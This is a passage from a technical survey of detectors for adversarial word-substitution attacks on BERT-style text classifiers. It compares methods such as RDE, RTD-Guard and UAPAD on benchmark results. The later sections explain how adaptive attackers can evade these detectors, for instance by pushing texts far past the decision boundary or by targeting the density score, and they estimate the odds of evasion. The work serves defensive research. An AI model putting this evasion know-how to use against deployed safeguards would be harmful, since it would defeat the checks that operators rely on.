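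Chiang and Lee found that out-of-distribution texts stood out from the first layer onwards. Attacked texts were hard to distinguish from normal ones in the early layers, and detection improved abruptly from about layer 10. In the IMDB classifier, SST-2 and Yelp reviews became more like normal texts in the later layers, while AG News texts stayed clearly different.

The delay for attacked texts may occur partly because word changes reach [CLS] slowly. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Chiang and Lee saw a weaker form of the same pattern when they averaged all the token vectors.

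The difference between layers suggests a way to tell the two groups apart. Chiang and Lee first use the hidden vectors to remove out-of-distribution texts, then use the classifier's confidence to separate attacked texts from normal ones. They report excellent results for both steps. But the second step relies on the assumption that low confidence means an attack, so it would group the attacked review in the table of film reviews with the lukewarm one.

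### Embeddings compared with logits

If attacks can be detected because the classifier has low confidence on them, a detector shouldn't need all 768 coordinates of the embedding. Colombo and colleagues applied their two scores to both the embedding and the logits (two for IMDB and SST-2, four for AG News). The false alarm rate is the share of clean texts flagged at a threshold that catches 90% of attacks.

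| Classifier | Score | AUROC, embedding | AUROC, logits | False alarms, embedding | False alarms, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mahalanobis distance | 88.8% | 90.1% | 49.7% | 32.3% |
| BERT | Halfspace-mass depth | 92.0% | 91.9% | 32.1% | 35.8% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis distance | 89.9% | 90.0% | 44.1% | 31.9% |
| RoBERTa | Halfspace-mass depth | 93.4% | 92.8% | 29.0% | 32.1% |

Reducing the embedding to two or four numbers slightly raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance and cut its false alarms by about a third. Most of the information this score can use must therefore lie in the few directions that affect the label.

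The other directions could still contain evidence that Mahalanobis distance misses because it is sensitive to low-variance noise. Halfspace-mass depth is less affected by that noise, and it did slightly better on the embedding than on the logits. The gain is at most 0.6 points of AUROC and about three or four points of false alarms. Colombo and colleagues don't report whether the two versions caught the same attacks. If they didn't, combining them could help more than either average suggests.

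A distance computed on logits also differs slightly from confidence. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. The pairs (4, 1) and (1, −2) both give a probability of 95%, but one may be far from the class average and the other close to it. Mahalanobis distance also treats a text as suspicious if the classifier is far more confident than usual. The comparison is thus consistent with a detector that mostly measures low confidence, but a direct test needs confidence itself as a baseline, and Colombo and colleagues use only Mahalanobis distance and perplexity.

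### Whether detectors mostly measure low confidence

Uncertainty and Mahalanobis distance can be nearly the same measurement, although studies of attack detection often treat them as separate approaches, as *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022) does. In the earlier example of two round clouds of film reviews, an attacked review just past the decision boundary is 2.9 standard deviations from the centre of its new class, and the ideal classifier gives that class a probability of about 0.65. An unaltered lukewarm review at the same point has the same distance and probability, so only a difference in some other direction could separate the two reviews.

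In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on RDE. The attacks that RDE detected tended to have a small gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, while those it missed tended to have a large one. Yin and colleagues then made "far-boundary" attacks, which keep replacing words until the wrong label reaches a set probability. They chose 0.9 for SST-2 and Yelp so that the classifier's average confidence was about the same on attacked and clean texts.

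| Dataset | Attack | RDE's AUROC | RDE's F1 score | Attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 81.5% | 45.0% | about 32% |
| SST-2 | Pruthi | 72.6% | 30.8% | about 20% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 82.7% | 44.6% | about 32% |
| Yelp | Pruthi | 85.2% | 47.9% | about 35% |

The last column can be calculated from the F1 scores because the test used equal numbers of attacked and clean texts. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, RDE detected 66% to 74% of ordinary TextFooler attacks on SST-2 and 96% to 98% on Yelp, depending on the classifier. Much of its success at this threshold therefore seems to depend on attacks stopping near the boundary.

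Yin and colleagues call these results worse than random guessing, which they give an F1 score of 50%. But that is the score for flagging half of all texts at random. Flagging a random 10%, to match RDE's false positive rate, would score only about 17%. RDE does better than chance, and its AUROC is well above 50% in all four tests.

This remaining success could come from evidence other than confidence, but matching the averages doesn't establish that. Suppose the classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 0.99 for 90% of clean texts and 0.60 for the other 10%, an average of 0.951. If every attacked text has a probability of exactly 0.951, the averages match, but the attacked texts are still less confident than 90% of the clean ones. A detector using confidence alone would then have an AUROC of 90%.

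Yin and colleagues included plain confidence as a baseline, which also became much worse on far-boundary attacks. A stricter test would pair each attacked text with a clean one that has the same predicted label and confidence. If RDE still gave the attacked text the higher score in most pairs, its scores would have to depend on something besides the label and confidence.

Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller drop on IMDB. When they made TextFooler continue until BERT gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9, RDE's AUROC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. With the same threshold, it fell to 82.7% on Yelp in Yin and colleagues' test, although both datasets consist of long reviews. It isn't clear why the results differ. Low confidence explains a substantial part of detection in some settings, but how much apparently varies between datasets or experimental set-ups.

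### How the choice of texts makes detection look easier

Both detection benchmarks keep only successful attacks, which usually end just past the decision boundary, while most clean texts are far from it. Because of this selection, the classifier is usually less confident about the attacks than about the clean texts, regardless of which detector is being tested.

In some tests, most attacks fail. BAE, for example, succeeded on only 14% of AG News texts. RDE detected those successful attacks with an AUROC of 96.9%, but if it scored the failed ones exactly like clean texts, its AUROC over all attempts would be about 57%. It is therefore unsurprising that Yoo and colleagues saw a sharp drop after adding failed attacks.

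Whether this drop matters depends on what the defender wants. A failed attack doesn't harm a filter that only needs correct labels, but a company measuring customers' opinions may still want to discard the altered text.

Misclassified clean texts are the opposite case, since the classifier gets them wrong without an attack. BERT mislabels about 8% of IMDB reviews. Suppose a detector always gave attacked reviews higher scores than correctly classified ones, but did no better than chance at telling attacked reviews from misclassified ones. Its AUROC would be 96% with the misclassified reviews in the clean group. Removing them would raise it to 100% and hide the detector's only weakness.

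Yoo and colleagues keep misclassified texts in the clean group, so their results limit how badly RDE can handle them. Against TextFooler on IMDB, RDE scored an attacked review as less suspicious than a clean one in only 2.3% of comparisons. Even if all of those comparisons involved misclassified reviews, the attacked review would still look more suspicious than a misclassified one about 72% of the time. On IMDB, then, RDE does more than detect classification errors. On SST-2, the attacked text scored as less suspicious in 12.3% of comparisons, and BERT misclassified only 7.6% of clean texts, so RDE could have scored every misclassified text as more suspicious than every attacked one.

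The clean group also includes lukewarm reviews that the classifier labels correctly, but only as often as they occur in the dataset. An average over all clean texts can therefore hide a high false-alarm rate for these reviews. Reporting the rate separately for each level of the classifier's confidence would show how many reviews with mixed opinions a filter would discard.

Neither benchmark includes out-of-distribution texts. In Uppaal and colleagues' test of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, the threshold that flagged 5% of IMDB reviews also flagged 38% of SST-2 sentences, which are harmless comments on films. At these rates, 10,000 IMDB reviews would produce 500 false alarms, and replacing 1,000 of them with short SST-2 sentences would raise the total to about 830. The embeddings from RoBERTa without fine-tuning would identify more than 99% of the SST-2 sentences at the same threshold, so a defender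 could use them to set such texts aside before looking for attacks.

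## Detection from instability and from word choice

A density score depends only on where a text's embedding lies, but two other signals of an attack don't require a model of normal embeddings. One is instability. Standard attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a small further change to the text may restore the original label. The other is odd wording, since replacement words are often rare or fit their sentence badly.

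In the attacked ten-word review, the negative logit leads by only 0.1. Changing "wonderful" to "wondrous" shifted the difference between the logits by 2.2, so hiding "wondrous" from the classifier has to undo only a small part of that shift to make the label positive again. In the unaltered review, the positive logit led by 3.5, so hiding any single word usually doesn't change the label. But deleting "never" flips the unaltered review too. A short text can depend on a single word, which makes false alarms likely on short texts.

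### Hiding one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, replace each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and record how far the predicted label still leads. If c is the label of the full text x, and o_y is the logit of label y, the word-level differential reaction (WDR) is

WDR(wᵢ) = o_c(x∖wᵢ) − max over y ≠ c of o_y(x∖wᵢ).

A negative value means that hiding the word changes the label. In one example, an attack on a negative film review replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly".

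| Hidden word (original / attacked) | Lead of the predicted label, original | Lead of the predicted label, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

A lead of 4.02 corresponds to a probability of 98%, so the classifier assigned the wrong label with high confidence. Checking confidence alone would not have detected this attack, but hiding "tough" does detect it. The attack also made the classifier's output more sensitive to words that hadn't been changed. Hiding "absolutely" lowers the lead by 0.03 in the original and by 3.23 in the attacked version.

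The detector sorts a text's WDR values and passes them to a set of decision trees, which Mosca and colleagues trained on 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked texts. After training on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT on IMDB, it reached an F1 score of 92.1% on PWWS, 94.2% on TextFooler and 88.0% on BAE. On MR, where each text is a single sentence, its F1 score for PWWS fell to 74.1%. It still caught 85.1% of those attacks, so false alarms account for much of the drop. Mosca and colleagues' explanation is that, as in the "never" example, a short clean text may contain a few words that matter as much as an attacker's replacements.

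The method needs one query per word, which makes it slow on long reviews.

### Gradients, sharpness and universal perturbations

GradMask avoids most of these queries by using gradients to find the one or two most influential words. It masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Its weakness is that influential words in a clean text carry the text's meaning. Zhu and colleagues found that masking more words made GradMask worse, mainly because it began to flag clean texts that had lost their key words.

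Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, look for a small change to the input that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible, and use the size of the increase as the suspicion score. Since a detector doesn't have the correct label, it has to compute the loss against the predicted one.

This score partly measures low confidence. With two classes and a logit lead of m for the predicted class, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose a small change lowers the lead by 1 in both an attacked and a clean text. The loss rises by 0.60 if the attacked text starts with a lead of 0.1, but by only 0.05 if the clean text starts with a lead of 3.5. The score is therefore 12 times higher for the attacked text, although the logit lead fell equally in both.

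*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents UAPAD, a detector that uses a single vector that changes the classifier's label for most inputs when added to their word vectors. UAPAD adds half of this vector to a text's word vectors and flags the text if its label changes. The defender needs the classifier's parameters but not its training data. Gao and colleagues computed the vector from unrelated sentence pairs, which they first adjusted until the classifier was more than 85% confident about them.

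Against TextFooler, UAPAD correctly classified 95.8% of texts as clean or attacked on AG News, 83.7% on SST-2 and 84.1% on IMDB. In the same tests, RDE reached 85.0%, 78.0% and 83.2%. These results probably understate RDE's accuracy on the longer texts, because the rates that Yoo and colleagues reported for it work out to about 93% on both AG News and IMDB, for an equal mix of clean and attacked texts. If RDE's accuracy on those two datasets is taken as 93%, UAPAD is still ahead on AG News and SST-2 but well behind on IMDB.

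Gao and colleagues also ran a harder test that included failed attacks. UAPAD's accuracy with TextFooler fell to 88.6% on AG News and 80.7% on SST-2. Their RDE figures in this test are less reliable, since five of the six IMDB figures are identical to the SST-2 ones.

UAPAD may do best on AG News partly because that dataset has four classes. The vector tends to push most texts towards one label, and it can't flip a text that already has that label. With two classes, more attacked texts are likely to have that label already. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that more classes make the vector easier to estimate.

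### Refilling the hidden words

*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces MLMD, a detector that masks each word and fills the gap with the three most likely candidates from RoBERTa's language model. It then counts how often the classifier gives the refilled text the same label as before. The label should change more often for an attacked text, because the language model is unlikely to produce the attacker's word.

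For BERT on AG News with TextFooler, MLMD had an accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 97.0% for WDR and 87.8% for FGWS. On IMDB, MLMD reached 94.6% and WDR 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain the method through the manifold conjecture, arguing that masking moves a text off the manifold and refilling brings it back to where normal texts lie.

Refilling played a smaller role in their ablation. With masks alone, accuracy on AG News was still 96.1% for TextFooler and 93.1% for PWWS, and refilling raised these figures by two to three points. Most of the evidence therefore comes from removing the attacker's words. Refilling may help simply because it fills the gaps that masks leave in clean texts.

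MLMD needs three queries per word, or nearly 500 for a median-length IMDB review. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose which words to mask, which cuts the number of queries by 70%. Accuracy against TextFooler on AG News barely changed, at 97.9%. The paper also adds refilling to GradMask, which raised GradMask's accuracy against TextFooler on IMDB from 92.2% to 94.7%.

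### Measuring how far the embedding moves

The detectors so far watch the classifier's output. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, watch the embedding instead, but they measure how far it moves when a word disappears, not where it lies. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the text's embedding h. GPS uses the average of the last-layer token vectors, leaving out special tokens such as [CLS].
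2. Rank the words by importance. The best version takes the gradient of the loss for the predicted label with respect to each token's input vector, and adds up the lengths of these gradients over the tokens in a word.
3. Mask each of the 20 most important words separately. If hₖ is the embedding with word k masked, the word's sensitivity is sₖ = 1 − cos(h, hₖ).
4. Write the sensitivity and importance of each word in their original order, with zeros for words that weren't masked, and pass the sequence to a small recurrent network that labels the text clean or attacked.

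The network has about 257,000 parameters and needs labelled examples of attacks. Tuck and Verma tested GPS on RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, using three datasets (IMDB, AG News and Yelp) and three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug). For each of the 18 combinations, they generated 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, half of them successful attacks.

The average sensitivity was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones. When it used gradients to choose the words, GPS averaged 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for Zheng and colleagues' sharpness score. Tuck and Verma describe GPS's accuracy as over 85%, but it was below 85% in five of the 18 tests, all of them with BERT-Attack. On that attack, the sharpness score averaged 85.1% and GPS averaged 83.2%.

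GPS transferred well between some settings. When trained on Yelp, it had an F1 score of 88.3% on Yelp and 87.8% on IMDB. But a version trained only on DeepWordBug's misspellings fell from 94.3% on that attack to 64.9% on BERT-Attack. GPS can also run with less computation, since masking five words preserved over 98% of the F1 score it achieved with 50.

Tuck and Verma didn't include RDE in their comparison. For RoBERTa on Yelp with TextFooler, GPS classified 89.9% of texts correctly, while Yoo and colleagues' results for RDE on the same dataset and attack imply at least 93%. The comparison is rough because the attacked texts were different, but it gives no sign that measuring the embedding's movement works better than measuring its position.

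### Why random words reveal the instability but detect it less well

Tuck and Verma compared four ways of choosing the words to mask. Attention rollout traces how much information flows from each word through the network's layers, and Grad-SAM combines attention with gradients. The last column below shows the average accuracy across all 18 tests.

| Words chosen by | Sensitivity, clean | Sensitivity, attacked | Average ratio | Detection accuracy |
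|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 | 88.5% |
| Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 | 84.6% |
| Attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 | 79.1% |
| Random choice | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 | 77.5% |

Random words give nearly the same ratio as the gradient's choices but much worse detection. Grad-SAM has the lowest ratio and the second-best accuracy.

The ratios would be similar if an attack makes the classifier more sensitive to the whole text, because any selection of words would then show a higher average. In Mosca and colleagues' attacked review, hiding "absolutely" had a large effect even though the attack had not changed that word. Masking random words may detect the same sensitivity.

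But a ratio of averages doesn't determine how well a detector can separate individual texts. Suppose clean texts score 0.013 on average and attacked texts score 0.026, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.013. The AUROC is 76%. Halving the standard deviation raises the AUROC to 92%, although the ratio is still 2.

The recurrent network's input also shows which words are sensitive and how they compare with their neighbours, which an average would hide. This information helps most if the attacker's words are among the 20 selected. On Yelp, ranking words by gradient put over 80% of the replaced words in the top 20 when the attack had changed no more than six. Twenty random words from a median-length Yelp review would include 13% of the replaced words on average. Across the four selection methods, better rankings of the replaced words were associated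 with higher accuracy on AG News and Yelp (rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.72), though not clearly on IMDB (0.25).

The comparison is confounded, however, because GPS gives every word an importance of 1 when it chooses words at random. The network therefore loses the importance scores as well as the better choice of words. Those scores contain information about confidence because, with two classes, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted label. This factor is 0.47 for the attacked ten-word review and 0.03 for the original, about 16 times smaller. GPS scales the scores using values from the whole training set, so the difference between texts should remain.

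Confidence can't fully explain the results, because Grad-SAM uses the gradient of the logit, which lacks the factor 1 − p, and still beats random choice by seven points. Two further tests would separate the effects of confidence and word choice. One would mask random words but keep their true gradient scores, and the other would mask the words selected by gradient but set every importance to 1.

### Rare and improbable words

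FGWS, short for frequency-guided word substitutions, relies on attackers' tendency to use rare words. It replaces every word below a frequency threshold with a more common synonym and flags the text as an attack if the classifier's confidence changes enough. The method therefore uses both word choice and instability.

FGWS works best against PWWS, with an AUROC of about 91% on AG News, IMDB and Yelp in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because both methods take their synonyms from WordNet, so FGWS can often reverse the swap. Against BAE, which picks words that suit the context, FGWS has an AUROC of only 70% to 72%. An attacker who knows about FGWS may also avoid it by using only frequent words, as *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) points out.

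Perplexity needs neither a synonym list nor the classifier. A language model such as GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and the perplexity of a text with n words is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Improbable words raise perplexity, but it depends on an average over the whole text, so a few of them have little effect in a long one. Suppose each replacement adds 5 to the sum of negative log probabilities. In the original experiments, TextFooler changed 22% of the words on AG News, which would multiply perplexity by about 3. On IMDB it changed 6.1%, which would multiply perplexity by only 1.36, less than the ordinary variation between reviews.

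Zhu and colleagues found that perplexity detected TextFooler examples with an AUROC of 88.6% on AG News and 75.1% on IMDB. It did worse against attacks that choose more fitting words. On AG News, its AUROC was 66.3% for BAE and 65.9% for TF-adjusted.

### RTD-Guard

Zhu and colleagues' detector, RTD-Guard, judges each word separately instead of averaging over the text. It relies on ELECTRA, an encoder whose training task resembles the detection of word substitution. During that training, a small language model replaces about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text with plausible alternatives. ELECTRA then has to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the finished model without fine-tuning:

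1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier labels the original text x and the masked text xᵐ. If c is the label it gives x, the suspicion score is [p(c | x) − p(c | xᵐ)]².
4. RTD-Guard flags the text if the score exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

For example, an attack on a report about an Olympic cycling race replaced 11 words, including "women" with "females" and "Wednesday" with "Domingos". The classifier changed its label from sports to science and technology, with 63% confidence. All five words that ELECTRA selected were replacements. Masking them restored the sports label with 98% confidence, although the other six replacements remained. Removing some of the altered words is enough to move an unstable text back across the decision boundary, so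 the detector doesn't have to find them all.

Masking has less effect on clean text, where ELECTRA tends to select names, rare terms and connecting words. Zhu and colleagues argue that this explains RTD-Guard's advantage over GradMask, whose gradients identify the words most important to the meaning. When they increased the number of masked tokens, RTD-Guard's F1 score held steady or improved while GradMask's fell.

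How RTD-Guard hides the suspicious tokens matters little. On TextFooler attacks against AG News classifiers, its AUROC was 98.4% when it masked the tokens, 97.6% when it deleted them and 98.0% when a language model refilled them. Replacing the large ELECTRA model with a 14-million-parameter one lowered the AUROC to 97.7%.

Zhu and colleagues don't report results for a version of RTD-Guard that masks five random tokens, or for a detector that uses ELECTRA's probabilities without querying the classifier. Those tests would show how much of RTD-Guard's success comes from instability and how much from word choice.

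### Requirements and scores

These detectors differ in how they score texts and in what the defender must have to use them. Below, "runs" means the number of times the classifier processes each text.

| Detector | Signal | Access to the classifier | Data the defender needs | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | position | embeddings | clean training texts | 1 |
| WDR | instability | logits | clean and attacked texts | about 1 per word |
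| GradMask | instability | gradients | texts for setting a threshold | 2, plus a gradient |
| Sharpness | instability | gradients | texts for setting a threshold | several |
| UAPAD | instability | parameters | unrelated texts | 2 |
| MLMD | instability | predicted labels | clean and attacked texts for the threshold | about 3 per word |
| GPS | instability | embeddings and gradients | clean and attacked texts | 21, plus a gradient |
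| Perplexity | wording | none | texts for setting a threshold | none |
| FGWS | wording and instability | confidence | word frequencies, attacked texts for the threshold | 2 |
| RTD-Guard | wording and instability | confidence | texts for setting a threshold | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues compared seven detectors on the attacked texts from Yoo and colleagues, using BERT classifiers. The averages below cover all 12 combinations of three datasets (AG News, IMDB and Yelp) and four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted). The times are for 2,444 AG News texts.

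| Detector | AUROC, AG News with TextFooler | AUROC, IMDB with TF-adjusted | Average AUROC | Attacks missed at a 10% false positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6% | 68.5% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 123 s |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 22.9% | 78 s |
| Plain Gaussian | 93.5% | 95.8% | 83.9% | 35.7% | 41 s |
| RDE | 97.1% | 98.0% | 95.8% | 7.8% | 64 s |
| GradMask | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 4.9% | 168 s |
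| WDR | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.5% | 4.2% | 384 s |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 35 s |

RTD-Guard had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations and was also the fastest. The exception was TF-adjusted on IMDB, where RDE and WDR did better. All the tests are in English, and RTD-Guard needs a version of ELECTRA for each language.

Even RTD-Guard would produce many false alarms if attacks were rare. Against TF-adjusted on AG News, it had an AUROC of 97.5% and caught every attack at a 10% false positive rate. By the same reasoning as for RDE, these figures imply that it caught at most 83% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If 1% of texts were attacks, fewer than half of its alarms at that false positive rate would be correct.

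### How much the embedding's position adds

RTD-Guard doesn't use the embedding, yet it beats the best density-based detector in nearly every test, so a defender doesn't need a model of normal embeddings to detect the standard attacks. RTD-Guard achieves this without training on attacked texts, which WDR requires.

Position in embedding space could still help detection if RDE catches attacks that RTD-Guard misses. There is a hint of this on IMDB, where RDE led by 1.5 points against TF-adjusted, an attack that uses close synonyms, which should be harder to recognize as replacements. But RTD-Guard led against the same attack by 2.1 points on AG News and 4.0 on Yelp, so close synonyms alone can't explain RDE's lead on IMDB.

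Zhu and colleagues compare the overall scores of the detectors but don't report whether the detectors miss the same texts. A direct test would be to combine RTD-Guard's score with the classifier's confidence and check whether adding RDE's score improves detection on new texts. If it didn't, the embedding's position would be a less effective measure of information that the other signals already provide.

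The overlap is probably large, because being just past the decision boundary gives an attacked text an unusual embedding, low confidence and an unstable label. Yin and colleagues' far-boundary attacks, which continue until the classifier is confident, would help to separate these signals. RDE did much worse on them, but Zhu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such attacks. In Mosca and colleagues' example, hiding one word reversed a label that the classifier had given a probability of 98%, which suggests that a label can be unstable even when confidence is high.

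An attack with fluent, common replacements would be a harder test for RTD-Guard, because ELECTRA might mask the wrong words. BAE is partly an attack of this kind. On AG News, perplexity detects it poorly, with an AUROC of 66.3%, but RTD-Guard reaches 97.8%. Judging each word in context and then checking the classifier's reaction evidently recovers much of the signal lost by averaging over the whole text. RDE reaches 95.3% on the same attack without examining the words, so a text's position in embedding space remains a useful signal when the defender has the embeddings but no suitable language model.

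## Attackers who know the detector

The detection results so far come mostly from fixed attacks, which search for a text that fools the classifier and ignore the detector. An adaptive attack also tries to evade the detector. The fourth claim in the case for detection is that even an adaptive attacker can't easily find a text that flips the classifier's label and also gets an ordinary score from the detector.

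*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector, but doesn't have the trained detector itself. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has its parameters.

Defenders have good reason to plan for a well-informed attacker. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public. RDE's code is public, so someone with the classifier and similar training texts could fit a close copy of it.

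### Why fixed attacks overstate detection

An attacker who learns about the detector can still use the old attack, so knowing about it can't make their best option worse. The detection rate for a fixed attack is therefore an upper bound on the detection rate for the best attack under the same limits.

The gap can be large because a fixed attack stops at the first text that flips the label, whether or not the detector would catch it. If every word of the ten-word review had 50 candidate replacements, there would be 15 million versions with exactly three words changed. Suppose one in 100,000 of them flips the label, and the detector misses one in 30 of those, roughly RDE's miss rate for TextFooler on IMDB. Five of the 150 successful versions would then go undetected, and an adaptive attack would search for one of those five.

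An attacker can improve the odds of evading a detector by trying several texts, just as with a classifier. If RDE's misses at a 10% false positive rate are independent, an attacker with 20 successful TextFooler attacks on different IMDB reviews has a 50% chance that at least one evades detection. Under the same assumption, three attacks on SST-2 give a 71% chance.

### Continuing past the boundary

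An attack that continues until the classifier is confident of the wrong label moves the text towards the middle of the wrong class, where a density score no longer flags it. The distance it has to move the text depends on the confidence it aims for. In the earlier example of two round clouds, each centred 3 units from the boundary, an ideal classifier's log-odds for the wrong label are six times the distance past the boundary.

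| Probability of the wrong label | Distance past the boundary | Distance from the centre of the wrong class | Share of that class further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.63 | 3.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 2.23 | 8.2% |
| 0.999 | 1.15 | 1.85 | 18% |

A detector with a 10% false positive rate would still flag the text when the classifier is already confident, at a probability of 0.99, but not at 0.999. Raising the classifier's confidence also may not correct what is unusual about the embedding in directions that don't affect the label.

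### The adaptive test of RDE

Yoo and colleagues tested this kind of attack on IMDB. Their attacker knows that RDE relies on the embedding but doesn't have the model's parameters. The researchers modified TextFooler and PWWS to stop only when the wrong label has a probability above 0.9. The table gives each detector's AUROC, with RDE's result for the original attacks in the first row.

| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
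|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE, original attack | 97.7% | 98.6% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| RDE | 94.7% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| RDE after fine-tuning | 95.6% | 94.5% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Plain Gaussian | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| FGWS | 87.9% | 90.5% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Perplexity | 79.0% | 84.4% | 73.7% | 81.7% |

RDE's AUROC fell by 2.8 to 5.7 points, though it still separated most attacked reviews from clean ones. With RoBERTa and TextFooler, RDE scored an attacked review as less suspicious than a clean one in 7.1% of comparisons, up from 1.4%.

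Yoo and colleagues report only AUROC for this test, which doesn't show how many attacks RDE would still catch at a fixed false positive rate. This detection rate can fall much further than AUROC. In Yin and colleagues' similar test on Yelp, RDE caught only about a third of TextFooler's attacks at a 10% false positive rate.

The attack needed a modest number of extra queries. For TextFooler against RoBERTa, the average rose from 625 to 786 per text, or by 26%. The attack also changed more words, which probably explains why the two detectors based on wording improved, perplexity by 2.0 to 6.0 points and FGWS by 0.8 to 2.5. FGWS overtook RDE in one of the four settings.

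Using both kinds of detector would therefore make this attack harder. An attacker who avoided rare words to evade FGWS would have fewer ways to reach the middle of the wrong class. Yoo and colleagues didn't test an attack aimed at both detectors, so their experiment doesn't measure how many fewer.

The defender can also adjust the classifier. Yoo and colleagues fine-tuned it for five steps on 80 attacked texts, training it to be as uncertain as possible about them. This moves attacked texts towards the decision boundary, away from the clean texts of either class. The fine-tuning recovered between 28% and 64% of the lost AUROC, and RoBERTa's accuracy on the original task barely changed (95.2% compared with 95.1%).

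The 80 texts came from the ordinary attacks, so the defender doesn't need examples of the adaptive one. But using them gives up one of RDE's main advantages, which is that it needs no attacked texts. Yoo and colleagues also don't report what happens when the attacker then adapts to the fine-tuned classifier.

### An attacker with full access

Yoo and colleagues accept that an attacker with access to all the parameters could easily evade RDE by targeting its density score. They approximated this attacker with a stronger version of the same attack, which continues until the classifier is almost certain of the wrong label. The resulting texts evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. Yoo and colleagues argue that human readers or other detectors would notice these texts.

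The experiment shows that one way of evading the detector damages the text, but not how much damage evasion requires. Aiming for near-certainty is an indirect way to get an ordinary density score, and it may take more word changes than a search that measures the score directly. Such a search could also reject ungrammatical candidates, so it might damage the text less.

The damage to the wording also matters only if a person or program checks for it. If a company automatically discards flagged reviews, nobody might read the rest, so the defender would need a second automatic check for poor wording, which would have its own false alarms.

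### The history of image detectors

Image detectors faced the same kind of test earlier and did worse. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. When the attacks targeted each detector specifically, all ten failed. Five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples came from the particular attacks used.

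Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data vary in around a point. It looked like a stronger candidate when Ma and colleagues proposed it in 2018. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested it on attacks that aim for higher confidence, using 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The confidence setting below is how far ahead, in logits, the attack tries to put the wrong label.

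| Confidence setting | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, AUROC | MNIST, detected | MNIST, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 99.1% | 58.6% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 53.8% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 83.2% | 36.8% | 78.6% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 82.9% | 31.5% | 77.8% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 82.9% | 48.9% | 81.9% |

These attacks didn't target LID, and the detector had the advantage of training on the same attack at the same confidence. Training the detector on all five confidence levels together made it worse overall, with detection rates of 45% or less at every level. A related attack that keeps the total change to the pixels small was also hard to detect. One version of it reduced detection on CIFAR-10 to 43% at the lowest confidence setting.

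Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images against one network and tested them on another, as an attacker with limited knowledge might. On MNIST at the highest confidence, 61% of the images fooled the second network and escaped its detector.

More recent work on geometric scores has had mixed results. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attacked models that combine images and text while also trying to lower the detector's score. The average distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of at least 96% on most of the ordinary attacks, but this fell to between 51% and 74% on the adaptive versions. LID stayed above 80% in 14 of 20 tests, but in the worst case it fell from 99.4% to 31.6%, meaning attacked images usually scored as more normal than clean ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call their method robust to adaptive attacks, which fits some of the LID results but not the neighbour-distance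 results near 50%.

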